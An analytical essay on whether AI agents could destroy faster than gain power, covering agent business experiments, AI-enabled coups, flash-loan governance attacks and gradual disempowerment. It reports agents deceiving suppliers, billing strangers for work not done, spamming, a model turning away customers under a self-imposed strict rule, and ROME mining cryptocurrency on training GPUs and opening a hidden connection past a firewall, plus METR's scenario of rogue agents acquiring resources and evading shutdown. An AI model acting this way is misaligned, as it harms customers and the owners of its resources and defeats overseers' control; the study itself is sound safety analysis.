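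By late 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency found that the attackers were exploiting familiar weaknesses and that AI gave them no ability a typical attacker lacked. AI had made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC warned that the UK would face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years.

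This is roughly what the formula would predict for the near future. AI reduces W for attackers who already know what they want to do, and organisations with well-known weaknesses have less time to fix them. The attacks the NCSC describes are not evidence that an agent could take down a well-defended grid in an afternoon.

### Work that keeps its own pace

Some harms need physical work as well as computer work. Making a biological weapon, for example, takes laboratory work that planning cannot replace. For these harms, F includes people's practical skill and the time materials take to grow, arrive or set.

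Hong and colleagues (2026) studied how AI affects practical skill in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They randomly chose which of 153 novices could use AI models while working on biology tasks in a real laboratory over several weeks. Access to the models made no significant difference to whether participants completed the core tasks.

The likely explanation is that written advice replaces only part of the practice that laboratory work requires. A beginner may know the next step and still do it badly. The trial found no significant difference, but a trial of this size could miss a modest effect. It also can't show how much a newer model would help someone with training, because the participants were novices and the models date from mid-2025 and are now well behind the best.

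Better advice could save time by preventing failures. Suppose an experiment takes ten days and works one time in five. A researcher who repeats it until it works will need 50 days on average. If an AI's advice raises the success rate to four in five, the average falls to 12.5 days. Perfect advice would lower it only to ten days, because the experiment itself takes that long.

Living cells show why that last part is hard to speed up. They can't divide faster than their chemistry allows, however much anyone knows about them. A culture that doubles once a day needs ten days to grow about a thousandfold, since 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024. Ten laboratories could grow ten such cultures in those ten days, but they couldn't grow one in a day. Robots might take over the handling, but they would also have to wait for the cells to divide.

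Shipping and construction are also slow. A container ship takes about a month to sail from Shanghai to Rotterdam, and a smarter captain couldn't make it go much faster. Builders commonly allow four weeks for concrete to reach its rated strength. They also need deliveries, permits and crews, and a delay in any of these can hold up the others. An AI could shorten some of the waiting by choosing air freight, a faster-setting concrete or a supplier with stock on hand, but the quicker physical process would then set the new minimum time.

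Physical limits protect best when an agent has to act again after the wait. If an agent must order equipment, wait three weeks for it and then give further instructions, the harm can't fit in a one-day episode. The wait gives no such protection if everything slow happens after the agent's last action, as with the thawing samples in the hospital freezer. Self-spreading software can likewise go on causing damage long after its author has stopped. An agent could also stop after persuading a contractor to do weeks of physical work, but the contractor would have weeks to become suspicious and refuse.

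The limits also apply to one method of doing harm, and an agent may find another that doesn't require building anything new. In Ukraine, the companies had spent decades building a grid that operators could control remotely, and the attackers used those controls to switch it off. The repairs, unlike the attack, had to wait for equipment to be delivered and installed.

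## AI agents trying to build up money and resources

The attackers in Ukraine used an existing grid, but an agent trying to acquire its own money or equipment has to persuade customers to pay, find suppliers and wait for deliveries. Since 2025, several companies have given agents small businesses to run. The results are the best public evidence of how quickly an agent can build wealth by trading.

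### A simulated year with a vending machine

Andon Labs, a company that tests how well AI runs businesses, built the simulation *Vending-Bench 2*. A model starts with $500 and one vending machine in San Francisco. It looks for wholesalers online, negotiates and orders by email, fills the machine and sets the prices. The machine costs $2 a day, and the run ends early if the model doesn't pay this fee for more than ten days in a row. Suppliers may cheat or go bankrupt, and customers may demand refunds. The model's score is its bank balance after a simulated year.

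A full run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages. On a slide reproduced by AI Engineer (2026), Andon Labs puts it at about 2,000 turns, compared with 175 or fewer for the other benchmarks shown. The table combines the late-September leaderboard with results from Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026). The last row is Andon Labs' estimate for a strong human strategy, as Epoch AI reports it.

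| Player | Final balance | Average gain per day |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | $41 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $38 |
| Claude Opus 5 | $11,182 | $29 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $24 |
| Strong human strategy | About $63,000 | $171 |

GPT-6 Astra multiplied its money 31 times, which is about five doublings, or an average of one every 74 days. The growth slows over time because one machine can sell a limited number of drinks a day, so income stays roughly level while the balance rises. At $41 a day, doubling the final $15,515 would take another year. The owner would need more machines to keep doubling at the earlier pace, and the task includes only one.

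Some of these scores may be too low. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 came 12th in November because it recognised the test and remembered reading the paper about it. The model suspected that failing suppliers and complaining customers were traps, so it placed small orders and missed the wholesale discounts.

Other scores may be too high because a real supplier might respond to deception by stopping deliveries or suing. Andon Labs found that Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 all deceived suppliers. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for, and Opus 5.5 made up price histories to bargain with. The simulation is also faster than a real business. A model can finish a simulated week as fast as it can write its messages, but a real machine needs a week to make a week's sales.

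### Real shops and real customers

In Anthropic's *Project Vend*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month in 2025, with help from Andon Labs. It was good at finding unusual products that staff asked for, but it lost money and once claimed to be a human in a blue blazer. Anthropic later recalled that employees had also talked it into selling tungsten cubes well below cost. Anthropic concluded that it wouldn't hire the agent to run a vending business.

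The second phase went better. Anthropic switched to newer models, gave the agent better tools for tracking customers and stock, and added a second agent as its chief executive. The shop expanded to three locations and became profitable, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*, though the agent still made legal mistakes and people could still manipulate it. The sums stayed small, with the shop at one point having reached $2,649.20 of its $15,000 quarterly target, according to a news summary of *Project Vend*.

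These shops had unusual advantages: their customers worked in the same building and enjoyed the experiment, and people did the physical work. According to Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), the company had installed seven such machines in the offices of AI and related companies by that month and would restock them for a fee when an agent asked.

In 2026 Andon Labs leased a café in Stockholm and gave an agent called Mona a budget and full authority over operations, according to PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026). Mona made 44,000 kronor (roughly $5,000) in sales, before rent, wages and coffee, according to the news tracker Distill Intelligence. Fortune (2026) reported that Lukas Petersson of Andon Labs said AI does better the simpler the business is, and that cafés and shops are messier than vending machines because they involve contractors, baristas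 and regulators.

Agents have done worse when they had to find customers themselves. In Bottleneck Labs' *GPT 5.6 Sol Ran a Real Business*, an agent had 24 hours to expand an existing phone app. It made 1,129 tool calls, about one every 76 seconds, and gained five users and no new revenue. It improved the code early on, then spent most of the day looking for a way to reach people.

The company then gave seven models $300 and a computer each for 72 hours and told them to make as much money as possible (Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026)). None earned anything. Qwen 3.8's providers blocked it for sending too many emails, so it billed strangers $12,431 for work it hadn't done. Grok 4.5 collected about 780 job seekers' addresses and spammed them until one person complained in public. Muse was idle for more than 40 hours in a row.

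In the latest test, Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench*, three stronger models (Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon) each started five businesses of their own design, with $1,000 per business. After 77 hours, all 15 businesses had lost money. Together they had made 12 sales worth $825.91 and lost $2,742, not counting the cost of running the models (Faisal, 2026, *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours*).

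GPT-6.2 Astra came first by losing the least, an average of $89 per business, but it sold nothing. It turned away customers because it applied the 24-hour delivery rule too strictly. Fable 5.2 made 11 of the 12 sales, mostly funeral programmes and permit reports for builders, but spent heavily on advertising and lost an average of $203.

Fable turned 1.7% of clicks on its advertisements into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. If it had matched the 4%, with the same average sale and no extra costs, its revenue would have been about $1,640 instead of $698, and its five businesses would have lost about $70 in total instead of $1,013. That supports Andon Labs' view that the models are getting close to running a profitable business. However, eleven sales are a very small sample, and serving more customers would have added costs.

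Most human founders would also fail a three-day test of a new business, though most agents run for less than three days.

### An agent that mined cryptocurrency unasked

In all those tests, people told the agents to make money. In *Let It Flow* (2025), the developers of ROME, an AI agent built for software work, reported a case where nobody had told it to.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall warned the team training ROME that its training servers were probing internal networks and producing traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a wrong setting or an outside attacker, but the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own records and found that the traffic matched episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code.

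ROME mined cryptocurrency on some of the GPU chips that the team had provided for training. It also opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba server to an outside computer, which could have let someone get past the firewall. Neither act was part of its tasks or helped to complete them. The developers call this behaviour an "instrumental side effect" of training an agent to use tools by trial and error, but that phrase describes what happened more than it explains it, because the training didn't reward ROME for owning coins.

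The developers' account of the incident omits how long the mining lasted, how many GPUs ROME used and how much it earned. The account therefore shows that an agent may take resources without being told to, but not how fast it could accumulate them. An agent can start mining with only a few commands, but its income then depends on how many chips it uses and how long they run. If each GPU earned $1 a day, 1,000 GPUs would take almost three years to earn $1 million, and the team would very likely have noticed sooner that they were missing.

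### What METR expected of rogue agents in 2024

In 2024 METR studied whether AI agents could escape human control, pay for their own computing and multiply. According to PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *METR researchers warn rogue AI agents could multiply and acquire resources*, METR concluded that agents could earn a lot in existing scam markets and obtain GPUs through illegitimate channels, and that authorities would probably find it impractical to shut down agents that hid well.

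METR's example was business email compromise, in which criminals pose as an executive or supplier and ask a company for a payment. Agents that captured 5% of this market would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. If they earned $200 million and could rent advanced GPUs for $2 an hour each, they could keep about 11,000 running all year. The number of agents those GPUs could support depends on the size of the model and how much computing each agent does.

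METR nevertheless gave lower priority to setting a specific test threshold for this threat and focused on more basic abilities, such as adapting to new situations and working autonomously.

Agents have since become much better at some of what METR's scenario requires. GPT-6.2 Astra can break through a simulated company network in about 15 hours, a skill that would help an agent steal computing power. Some agents also have bank accounts and debit cards, which Andon Labs supplied to the businesses in its latest test.

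Their earnings have improved less. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent about $2,800 on computing in three days, or $133 a day each, even though most of them were idle much of the time. That daily cost is more than three times GPT-6 Astra's average daily gain in the vending simulation. An agent with those earnings and computing costs would soon run out of money, unless it stole the computing as ROME did.

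These tests are weak evidence of how much AI agents could earn through crime, however. Andon Labs banned unsolicited messages. Bottleneck Labs cancelled Qwen's false invoices at once, so nobody knows whether any of the strangers would have paid. A model without safeguards, or one that criminals had trained for fraud, might earn far more than one running a shop honestly.

### From $10,000 to $1 billion

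Growth by doubling sounds faster than any shop could manage. The number of doublings needed is

n = log<sub>2</sub>(target ÷ starting amount)

Turning $10,000 into $1 billion means multiplying it by 100,000, which takes about 16.6 doublings.

| Time per doubling | Time from $10,000 to $1 billion |
|---|---|
| One day | 17 days |
| One week | About 4 months |
| One month | About 17 months |
| 74 days, GPT-6 Astra's average in the vending simulation | About 3.4 years |
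| 2.6 years, a steady 30% annual return | About 44 years |

At one doubling a month, the agent has only $41 million after a year, and it makes half of the billion in the last month before it reaches $1 billion. Reaching that total therefore depends mainly on whether the agent can keep doubling its money once it is already rich, and early success is weak evidence that it can.

Market size is the firmest limit. Doubling every week would turn $10,000 into more than the world's annual economic output in about 34 weeks, so the doubling has to stop well before then. Most opportunities run out much earlier. A trading method that works with $10,000 may fail with $100 million because the trader's own orders move the price, as Knight Capital's did. In METR's scam example, agents earning $200 million a year would need five years to collect $1 billion unless they took a larger share or found another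 source of income.

Winning customers takes time, and an AI agent can do little to make them need what it sells more often. Doubling a business's advertising usually less than doubles its sales, because the extra advertisements reach less interested people. Running many businesses at once helps only partly. All 12 sales in Andon Labs' test came through Google's advertisements. If an agent ran a thousand shops that relied on the same channel, the shops would bid against each other, and Google could stop all of them by suspending the agent's accounts.

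Identity checks are another obstacle, because banks and online services ask who owns an account. In Andon Labs' test, Gemini 4 Neon twice entered a made-up birth date, Fable 5.2 refused to, and GPT-6.2 Astra asked for human help 21 times. A website may accept a false birth date, but a bank that requires documents is less likely to. An agent could pay people to open accounts for it, but this takes time, and any of them could report the agent or keep the money.

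Growth also makes an agent easier to detect. Email providers blocked Qwen within three days, when it had still earned nothing. An unknown company that went from $41 million to $1 billion in under five months would attract the attention of banks, tax authorities and competitors. Some fast-growing companies survive that attention because their business is legal and their owners can explain it. An agent hiding its identity would probably have to grow more slowly.

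### Robots that build more robots

Money can move in seconds, but factories can't. Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, estimated how fast physical production could grow in *The Industrial Explosion* (2025). It described three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output about tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. With present-day physical technology, this whole system could copy itself about once a year.
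3. Very small machines build other machines atom by atom or nearly so. Forethought argued, partly by analogy with living things, that these might eventually copy themselves in days or weeks.

The second estimate is the most useful for comparison because it doesn't depend on inventing new physical technology. Going from 10,000 robots to a billion takes 16.6 doublings, the same number as for the money, so it would take about 17 years at one doubling a year. Forethought expects doublings to speed up as the technology improves, which would shorten this considerably.

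One objection is that everything in the system has to double together. Robots need motors, chips, metals and electricity, and the factories that make those need their own supplies. If a robot factory could copy itself in six months but its power supply took two years to double, growth would slow to the power supply's rate once the spare capacity ran out. Mines, permits and large transformers all take a long time.

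American factories built about 19,000 aircraft in 1941 and 86,000 in 1943, so output doubled about once a year. But they did it by taking workers and materials from the rest of the economy, which a robot economy trying to double everything could not do. Superhuman planning could find substitutes for scarce parts and reduce waste, but nobody has good data on how much that would help. Even doubling every year would be far too slow for an agent to build up resources this way in a single run, and the early stages would need a great many people to cooperate.

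### Taking wealth that already exists

An agent can avoid most of this waiting by stealing money. If it steals $1 billion, it needs no doublings to reach that amount. If it steals $10 million, it needs only 6.6, ten fewer than if it starts with $10,000.

In February 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit, a theft the FBI blamed on North Korea. Bybit's staff had approved what looked like a routine transfer. Seventeen days earlier, the attackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, the company whose wallet software Bybit used, and they then altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens. Their full preparation took longer than 17 days, since they also needed to choose the target and learn how it worked. Money that doubled every month would take about 30 times as long as those 17 days to grow from $10,000 to $1 billion.

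Keeping stolen money is harder. Cryptocurrency transfers are final, but they are also public, so investigators can follow the coins from one address to the next, and exchanges can freeze them when they arrive. In 2016 a thief took about 120,000 bitcoin, then worth about $71 million, from the exchange Bitfinex. Over the next five years, only about 25,000 of them left the thief's wallet. In 2022 US authorities seized most of the rest, by then worth $3.6 billion, and arrested the thief and an accomplice.

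An agent that stole money would need time to use it. It would have to find sellers willing to supply computers, factories or labour without asking many questions, and turning money into political power would take even longer. This delay doesn't help the victim. The Bitfinex thief had five years to spend the stolen coins and mostly failed, but the exchange had lost them on the first day.

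## Coups, gradual entrenchment and a takeover by borrowed votes

In April 2022, a thief borrowed money to gain control of Beanstalk Farms, a financial project that ran as software on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The thief held control for a few seconds and used it to steal from the project. The theft shows that gaining control does not always take months.

### Control for a single transaction

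People who deposited tokens in Beanstalk could vote on changes to its software. Once a proposal had been public for 24 hours, a two-thirds majority could enact it immediately through an emergency function. The software then carried out the proposal, even if it gave away everyone's deposits.

The attack had five steps, according to CertiK's *Revisiting Beanstalk Farms Exploit* and Halborn's *Explained*:

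1. The attacker deposited some tokens, which gave them the right to make proposals, and submitted one that would transfer Beanstalk's assets.
2. The attacker waited 24 hours.
3. On 17 April, the attacker took out a flash loan and used it to get 79% of the votes.
4. The attacker called the emergency function, and the software paid out the assets.
5. The attacker repaid the loan.

The last three steps took place in one transaction. The borrower of a flash loan repays it within the same transaction. If the repayment fails, the network cancels the whole transaction, so the lender risks nothing and doesn't need to know who the borrower is. This loan came to more than $1 billion, according to Veridise's *Flash loan governance vulnerability*. The attacker therefore didn't have to spend years building up that sum, as an agent earning it by trading would.

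The attacker had 79% of the vote, well above the two-thirds needed to pass the proposal. To block it, honest voters would have needed almost twice as many votes as they had.

Beanstalk lost about $182 million, but CertiK puts the attacker's profit at $76 million. Much of the difference was probably the value of Beanstalk's own currency, which collapsed after the theft. The project had no way to reverse the transfer, so it offered the thief a reward for returning 90% of the money (Morris, 2022, *Hackers stole $182 million in crypto*).

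Ethereum added a new block of transactions about every 13 seconds at the time, so execution took seconds. Preparation took at least a day, plus however long the attacker spent studying the rules and writing the code. An agent could do this in one episode only if it could wait the full day. Otherwise, it could submit the proposal in one episode and enact it in another.

The proposal was public for the whole 24 hours, and nobody stopped it. Anyone who checked the votes during that time would have seen no danger, because the attacker didn't yet have the votes to pass it. Veridise blames Beanstalk's practice of measuring voting power at the moment of the decision instead of at a fixed earlier point. If Beanstalk had counted only the votes that existed when the attacker made the proposal, the loan would have been useless.

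The attacker controlled only one program, which automatically carried out whatever the majority voted for. Someone who borrowed 79% of the shares in an ordinary company would still have to deal with directors, banks and courts, any of which could refuse or delay.

### Why a coup can be over in a day

People who want to seize a government also need soldiers and officials to follow their orders. Powell and Thyne (2011), in *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, introduced a widely used dataset of coup attempts. They define a coup as an illegal, open attempt by the military or other insiders to remove the head of government, and count it as successful if the plotters keep power for at least seven days.

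*Coups and regimes*, which draws on their data, gives 491 attempts since 1950, about half of them successful. That success rate covers only open attempts, and leaves out plots that the authorities uncovered early or the plotters abandoned. Failure can mean prison, exile or death, so plotters tend to act only when they think they have a good chance.

For *Seizing Power*, the political scientist Naunihal Singh examined 471 coup attempts between 1950 and 2000 and drew on 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh describes a coup as a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what the others choose. Soldiers can't easily tell whether a coup will succeed, and joining the losing side is extremely dangerous, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*.

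A simple calculation shows how this can make a coup fast. Suppose an officer thinks the coup will succeed with probability p. Backing a failed coup brings a punishment F, and opposing a successful one brings a punishment S. An officer who cares only about avoiding punishment backs the coup when

p > F / (F + S)

If the punishments are equal, the threshold is 50%. If the punishment for backing a failed coup is three times as bad, the threshold is 75%. The formula doesn't include the officer's opinion of the government. The decision turns on p, which depends mostly on what other officers will do, and they are trying to guess the same thing. If a convincing broadcast raises everyone's estimate from 30% to 80%, an army can change sides within hours without anyone changing their politics. This is why plotters try to capture radio and television stations. Singh found that success was strongly correlated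 with plotters' ability to make their control look real and their victory look inevitable.

Systematic figures for the length of coups are hard to find, but a few well-documented cases give an idea of the range.

| Attempt | Time until the outcome was clear | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Korea, December 2024 | About six hours | Failed |
| Portugal, April 1974 | About 19 hours | Succeeded |
| Soviet Union, August 1991 | Three days | Failed |

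The Soviet case, to which Singh devotes a chapter, shows that official authority isn't enough for a coup to succeed. The plotters included the defence minister and the head of the KGB, the security service. But their leader's hands shook at a televised press conference, and Boris Yeltsin, the president of Russia, stood on a tank outside parliament and called for resistance. Commanders hesitated, and the coup collapsed.

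In South Korea, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. Legislators got into the parliament building and voted against it about two and a half hours later, and Yoon gave in before dawn. Because Yoon was already in office, this was an attempted self-coup and doesn't meet Powell and Thyne's definition of a coup.

Preparation is harder to time because plotters hide it. The officers who overthrew Portugal's dictatorship first met as a group in September 1973, about seven and a half months before the coup. They mainly complained about promotions at first, so the plot itself took less time. One regiment moved early, in March 1974, and turned back when the others didn't join it.

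Plotters spend much of this preparation finding out who will join, and anyone they approach might report them. Suppose each officer they approach has a 2% chance of doing so. After 50 independent approaches, the chance that nobody has reported them is 0.98<sup>50</sup>, or about 36%. An AI agent could send all 50 messages in a minute, but the recipients would be no less likely to report it.

### How long elected leaders take to entrench themselves

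An elected leader already has authority that coup plotters would have to seize, but usually takes years to remove the limits on it. The best measurements come from V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' democracy from 0 to 1. *A third wave of autocratization is here* (Lührmann and Lindberg, 2019) uses V-Dem data to identify 217 periods between 1900 and 2017 in which a country's score fell by at least 0.1 in total. Of these declines, 75 began in democracies.

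In those 75 cases, the median for the largest drop in any single year was 31% of the whole scale before 1994 and 8% after that. Earlier declines typically came from coups, foreign invasions or leaders who suddenly abolished elections or parliament. In 33 of the 47 more recent cases, leaders came to power legally and then gradually weakened democracy while keeping its institutions in place. By 2017, 18 of these 33 countries had ceased to be democracies, five had stopped the decline in time, and ten were still declining.

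Lührmann and Lindberg suggest that leaders now move slowly because openly seizing power provokes opposition at home and abroad. If so, the slowness is a tactic, and leaders could abandon it if opposition weakened. A ruler with enough authority can already move much faster. In 2024 the Emir of Kuwait announced that he was suspending parliament indefinitely, though Kuwait was not a democracy to begin with.

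*Democracy Report 2026*, the newest V-Dem report (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), also records a much faster decline. The United States' score on a related index, which gives more weight to courts, parliament and civil liberties, fell by 24% in 2025. Nord, Altman and colleagues estimate that a decline as large as the recent American one took Viktor Orbán over four years in Hungary, Aleksandar Vučić eight in Serbia, and Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey about ten each. Since 2000, only six countries have had larger one-year drops, five through military coups and one through a self-coup.

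These scores depend partly on experts' judgments, which a tense political climate could affect. The American decline is mainly in civil rights, free expression and limits on the president. V-Dem reassesses elections only in election years, and it rated the 2024 election free and fair. The score therefore shows how quickly checks on a leader can weaken, but not how long the leader can stay in power.

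Hungary shows how different those two things are. V-Dem classed it as a liberal democracy when Orbán took office in 2010 and as an autocracy with elections from 2018. On 12 April 2026 voters removed him after 16 years, according to Axios' *Earthquake in Hungary* (2026). The opposition won nearly 70% of the seats, but Chatham House's *Hungary election* (2026) said it was still unclear how far voters had also rejected his model of government.

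Repairing a democracy also takes time. Poland's declined from 2015 until a new government took office in 2023, and at the end of 2025 it was still below its 2015 level. That decline isn't irreversible harm in the sense used here, though some harms under governments that weaken democracy, such as deaths in custody, can be.

### Coups that need fewer people

Both coups and gradual entrenchment depend on people who might refuse to cooperate. The main argument for expecting AI to change this comes from Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar's 2025 paper on AI-enabled coups. They worry that a small group could seize power if AI did the work that rulers now need soldiers, officials and workers to do. Davidson discusses the paper in AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025).

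*Tom Davidson on how AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group* (Wiblin, 2025) describes three ways a group could seize power: turn an existing military against the government, build its own AI-controlled force, or win office and use AI to dismantle checks and balances. Developers could also build secret loyalties into an AI system, so that it appeared to serve its official users but served someone else.

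If AI systems controlled most of a country's weapons and shared a hidden loyalty, a coup might take minutes. The systems wouldn't need to guess which side would win, so the coordination problem that Singh describes would largely disappear. A group that built its own force would probably need years to acquire the factories and supplies. An elected leader who replaced uncooperative officials with AI might move faster than Orbán did, but would still face courts, voters and rivals as long as these had any power.

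One objection is that counting only the minutes a coup takes leaves out most of the time it needs. A country would first have to buy, test and deploy AI weapons on a large scale, and military purchases often take many years. It might also use several suppliers, whose systems wouldn't all share the same hidden loyalty. But the armed forces would do most of the buying, testing and deploying themselves, for ordinary military reasons, so the plotters' own preparation could be much shorter, just as the attackers in Ukraine didn't have to build the remote controls they used.

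A commenter on the LessWrong page for *AI-enabled coups* argues that plotters who relied on AI to seize power would have to trust it not to take power for itself, and couldn't easily use people to keep it under control. Sensible plotters would therefore want to test the AI thoroughly, which would lengthen their preparation, though reckless ones might skip the testing.

### Losing control without a coup

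*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose control without anyone plotting to take it. Companies replace workers with AI because it is cheaper, governments let AI make more decisions because it is more effective, and AI produces more of the culture people consume. Institutions now serve people partly because they depend on them as workers, taxpayers, voters and soldiers. As institutions depend on people less, they have less incentive to serve them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this could happen without any sudden advance in AI and could end in an existential catastrophe, a permanent loss of humanity's future.

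The argument implies a process of years or decades, involving a huge number of decisions by different people. No single agent could complete it in one episode. There might be no obvious first harmful act from which to measure execution time, which would also make response time hard to measure. Any one decision, such as automating an accounts department, may be reasonable and easy to reverse, even if their combined effect is not.

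In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) objects that society in this scenario slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. The scenario's feedback loops only make the problem worse, whereas people who saw what was happening might organise, pass laws or refuse to use the technology. Orbán's defeat supports this objection, since there was still enough opposition to remove his government after 16 years.

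Hungarians could still vote, though, and their government still depended on them. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would gradually lose that kind of influence. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether people will react while they still have the power to change course. Jedlička also argues that the expectation of very advanced AI could cause a sudden social upheaval, so the loss of influence might not stay gradual.

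Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher who studies AI risk, distinguishes decisive risk from accumulative risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt, such as an AI system suddenly seizing control. According to Jedlička's summary of Kasirzadeh's 2025 account, an accumulative catastrophe occurs when less severe harms wear down political and economic systems until a chain of events causes an irreversible collapse. The harms include manipulation, security threats, surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and rights violations. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) likewise describes small disruptions that weaken a society's resilience until a critical event triggers a catastrophe.

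Accumulative risk therefore combines a long period of weakening with a final event that may be very short. Silicon Valley Bank, for example, became fragile over years and collapsed in two days. Once a system has been weakened, a normally harmless action could do irreversible damage, even if the agent that took it did nothing to weaken the system.

The difficulty is that small harms don't necessarily accumulate, because societies also repair themselves. Suppose that a society has resilience R, loses d of it each month and repairs r. It then reaches zero after

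R / (d − r) months

With R at 100, d at 3 and r at 2, that takes 100 months, or a little over eight years. If repair rises from 2 to 2.9, it takes 1,000 months, or 83 years, and if repair reaches 3, it never happens. These numbers are invented, but they show how much the time depends on the repair rate. Repair is the kind of corrective feedback that Jedlička says Kasirzadeh's account also leaves out. A small error in the repair rate could make a forecast wrong by decades, even if its estimate of the harms is roughly right.

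### Seizing, holding and using control

Preparing to seize control often takes months, and establishing a lasting hold on it nearly always does. The seizure itself takes that long much less often, and how long someone needs to hold control depends on what they want to do with it. The Beanstalk attacker wanted money that the software would pay out at once, so a few seconds were enough. Orbán's party, which wanted to reshape a state, passed a new constitution about a year after winning the 2010 election but had to keep winning elections to keep governing.

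Keeping control is probably the hardest part of a takeover for an AI agent. An agent that took over a company's accounts or a ministry's computers would have to stop people from switching it off, changing passwords or ignoring its orders, which could take far longer than one episode. But it would need control only briefly if its goal was just to send a payment or delete a database.

Some institutions protect themselves by making people hold power for a while before they can use it for the most serious decisions. In Sweden, parliament normally has to pass a constitutional change twice, with a general election in between, so a party with a majority can't make the change unless the majority survives the election.

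Beanstalk's waiting period didn't work this way because the attacker didn't need a majority until it ended. If the rules had required the same votes at the start and end of the 24 hours, a flash loan couldn't have provided them. Borrowing $1 billion for a day at 5% a year would have cost only about $140,000, but an ordinary lender would have wanted collateral, and few people have $1 billion to offer.

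## Whether destruction is faster than gaining power

The table compares the main cases that bear on whether an AI agent could wreck something much faster than it could gain power. M marks a measured or recorded figure, E an estimate, and S a simulation result. Preparation covers only what the agent or the attackers did themselves.

| Harm and case | Preparation | Execution | Actions | Response | What people recovered |
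|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting data: PocketOS | A search for a token, length unknown | 9 seconds (M) | 1 (M) | Under 10 minutes (M) | Apparently all the data |
| Losing money: Knight Capital | None | 45 minutes (M) | About 4 million (M) | About 45 minutes (M) | Not the $460 million |
| Sending an order: Hawaii's false alert | None | Seconds (M) | 1 (M) | 2 minutes to notice, 38 to correct (M) | Calm, but perhaps not full trust |
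| Sending an order: nuclear strikes in Payne's games | None (S) | One turn (S) | 1 (S) | No chance to stop it (S) | Not simulated |
| Cutting off power: Ukraine, 2015 | 6 to 19 months (E) | About an hour (E) | Dozens (E) | Operators noticed at once but couldn't stop it (M) | Power within about 6 hours (E) |
| Building up money: GPT-6 Astra's vending machine | A year to gain $15,000 (S) | No harm followed | 3,000 to 6,000 messages (S) | Not tested | Not applicable |
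| Taking control: Beanstalk | At least a day (M) | Seconds (M) | A handful (E) | Nobody stopped it (M) | The project couldn't reverse the transfer |
| Taking control: Portugal, 1974 | Up to 7½ months (E) | About 19 hours (M) | Nobody counted | Too slow to save the government (M) | The old government never returned |

The execution times somewhat support the idea that destruction is faster than gaining power, though Beanstalk's thief took control as quickly as PocketOS's agent deleted a database. The preparation times support it much less. The hackers in Ukraine and the officers in Portugal both needed roughly half a year or more to prepare, although the hackers only cut off electricity for an evening and the officers took over a country.

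### When one broken part is enough

The main argument that destruction is faster is that many systems need every part to work, so a saboteur has to break only one. Suppose a machine has 100 essential parts and its builder gets each one right 99% of the time. If the parts are independent, the machine works only 37% of the time. A saboteur who tries to break all 100 parts, with just a 5% chance of success on each, will break at least one 99.4% of the time.

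A related argument is that far more arrangements of a machine's parts fail than work. Ten different parts can go into ten positions in 3,628,800 ways. If only one of these works, swapping any two parts breaks the machine, while randomly rearranging the parts of a broken machine has about a one in 3.6 million chance of repairing it. Building a machine therefore requires knowledge of its design that often isn't needed to break it.

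Herbert Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave an example that brings in time. Two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts, and the telephone keeps interrupting them. One of them, Tempus, builds each watch in a single sequence, and an unfinished watch falls apart when Tempus puts it down. The other, Hora, builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups at a time. If p is the chance of an interruption at each part, the average number of steps needed to finish a sequence of n parts is

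((1 − p)<sup>−n</sup> − 1) / p

The table assumes that each part takes a minute and that p is 1%.

| Parts in the watch | No interruptions | One long sequence | Groups of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 minutes | 11 minutes | 11 minutes |
| 100 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes | 1 hour 56 minutes |
| 1,000 | 16 hours 40 minutes | 4.4 years | 19 hours 34 minutes |

Tempus takes about 2,000 times as long as Hora to finish a watch with 1,000 parts. *Simon's Watchmakers and the Future of Courseware* (2016) quotes Simon's own rougher calculation, which gives about 4,000 times. One phone call can destroy hours of Tempus's work, and a long enough sequence of steps becomes almost impossible to finish.

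But Hora's method is also a good reply to the argument. Hora loses only about five parts on average when he is interrupted, because the finished groups hold together. How much one act can destroy depends on how the thing was built, and builders who expect interruptions can limit the loss.

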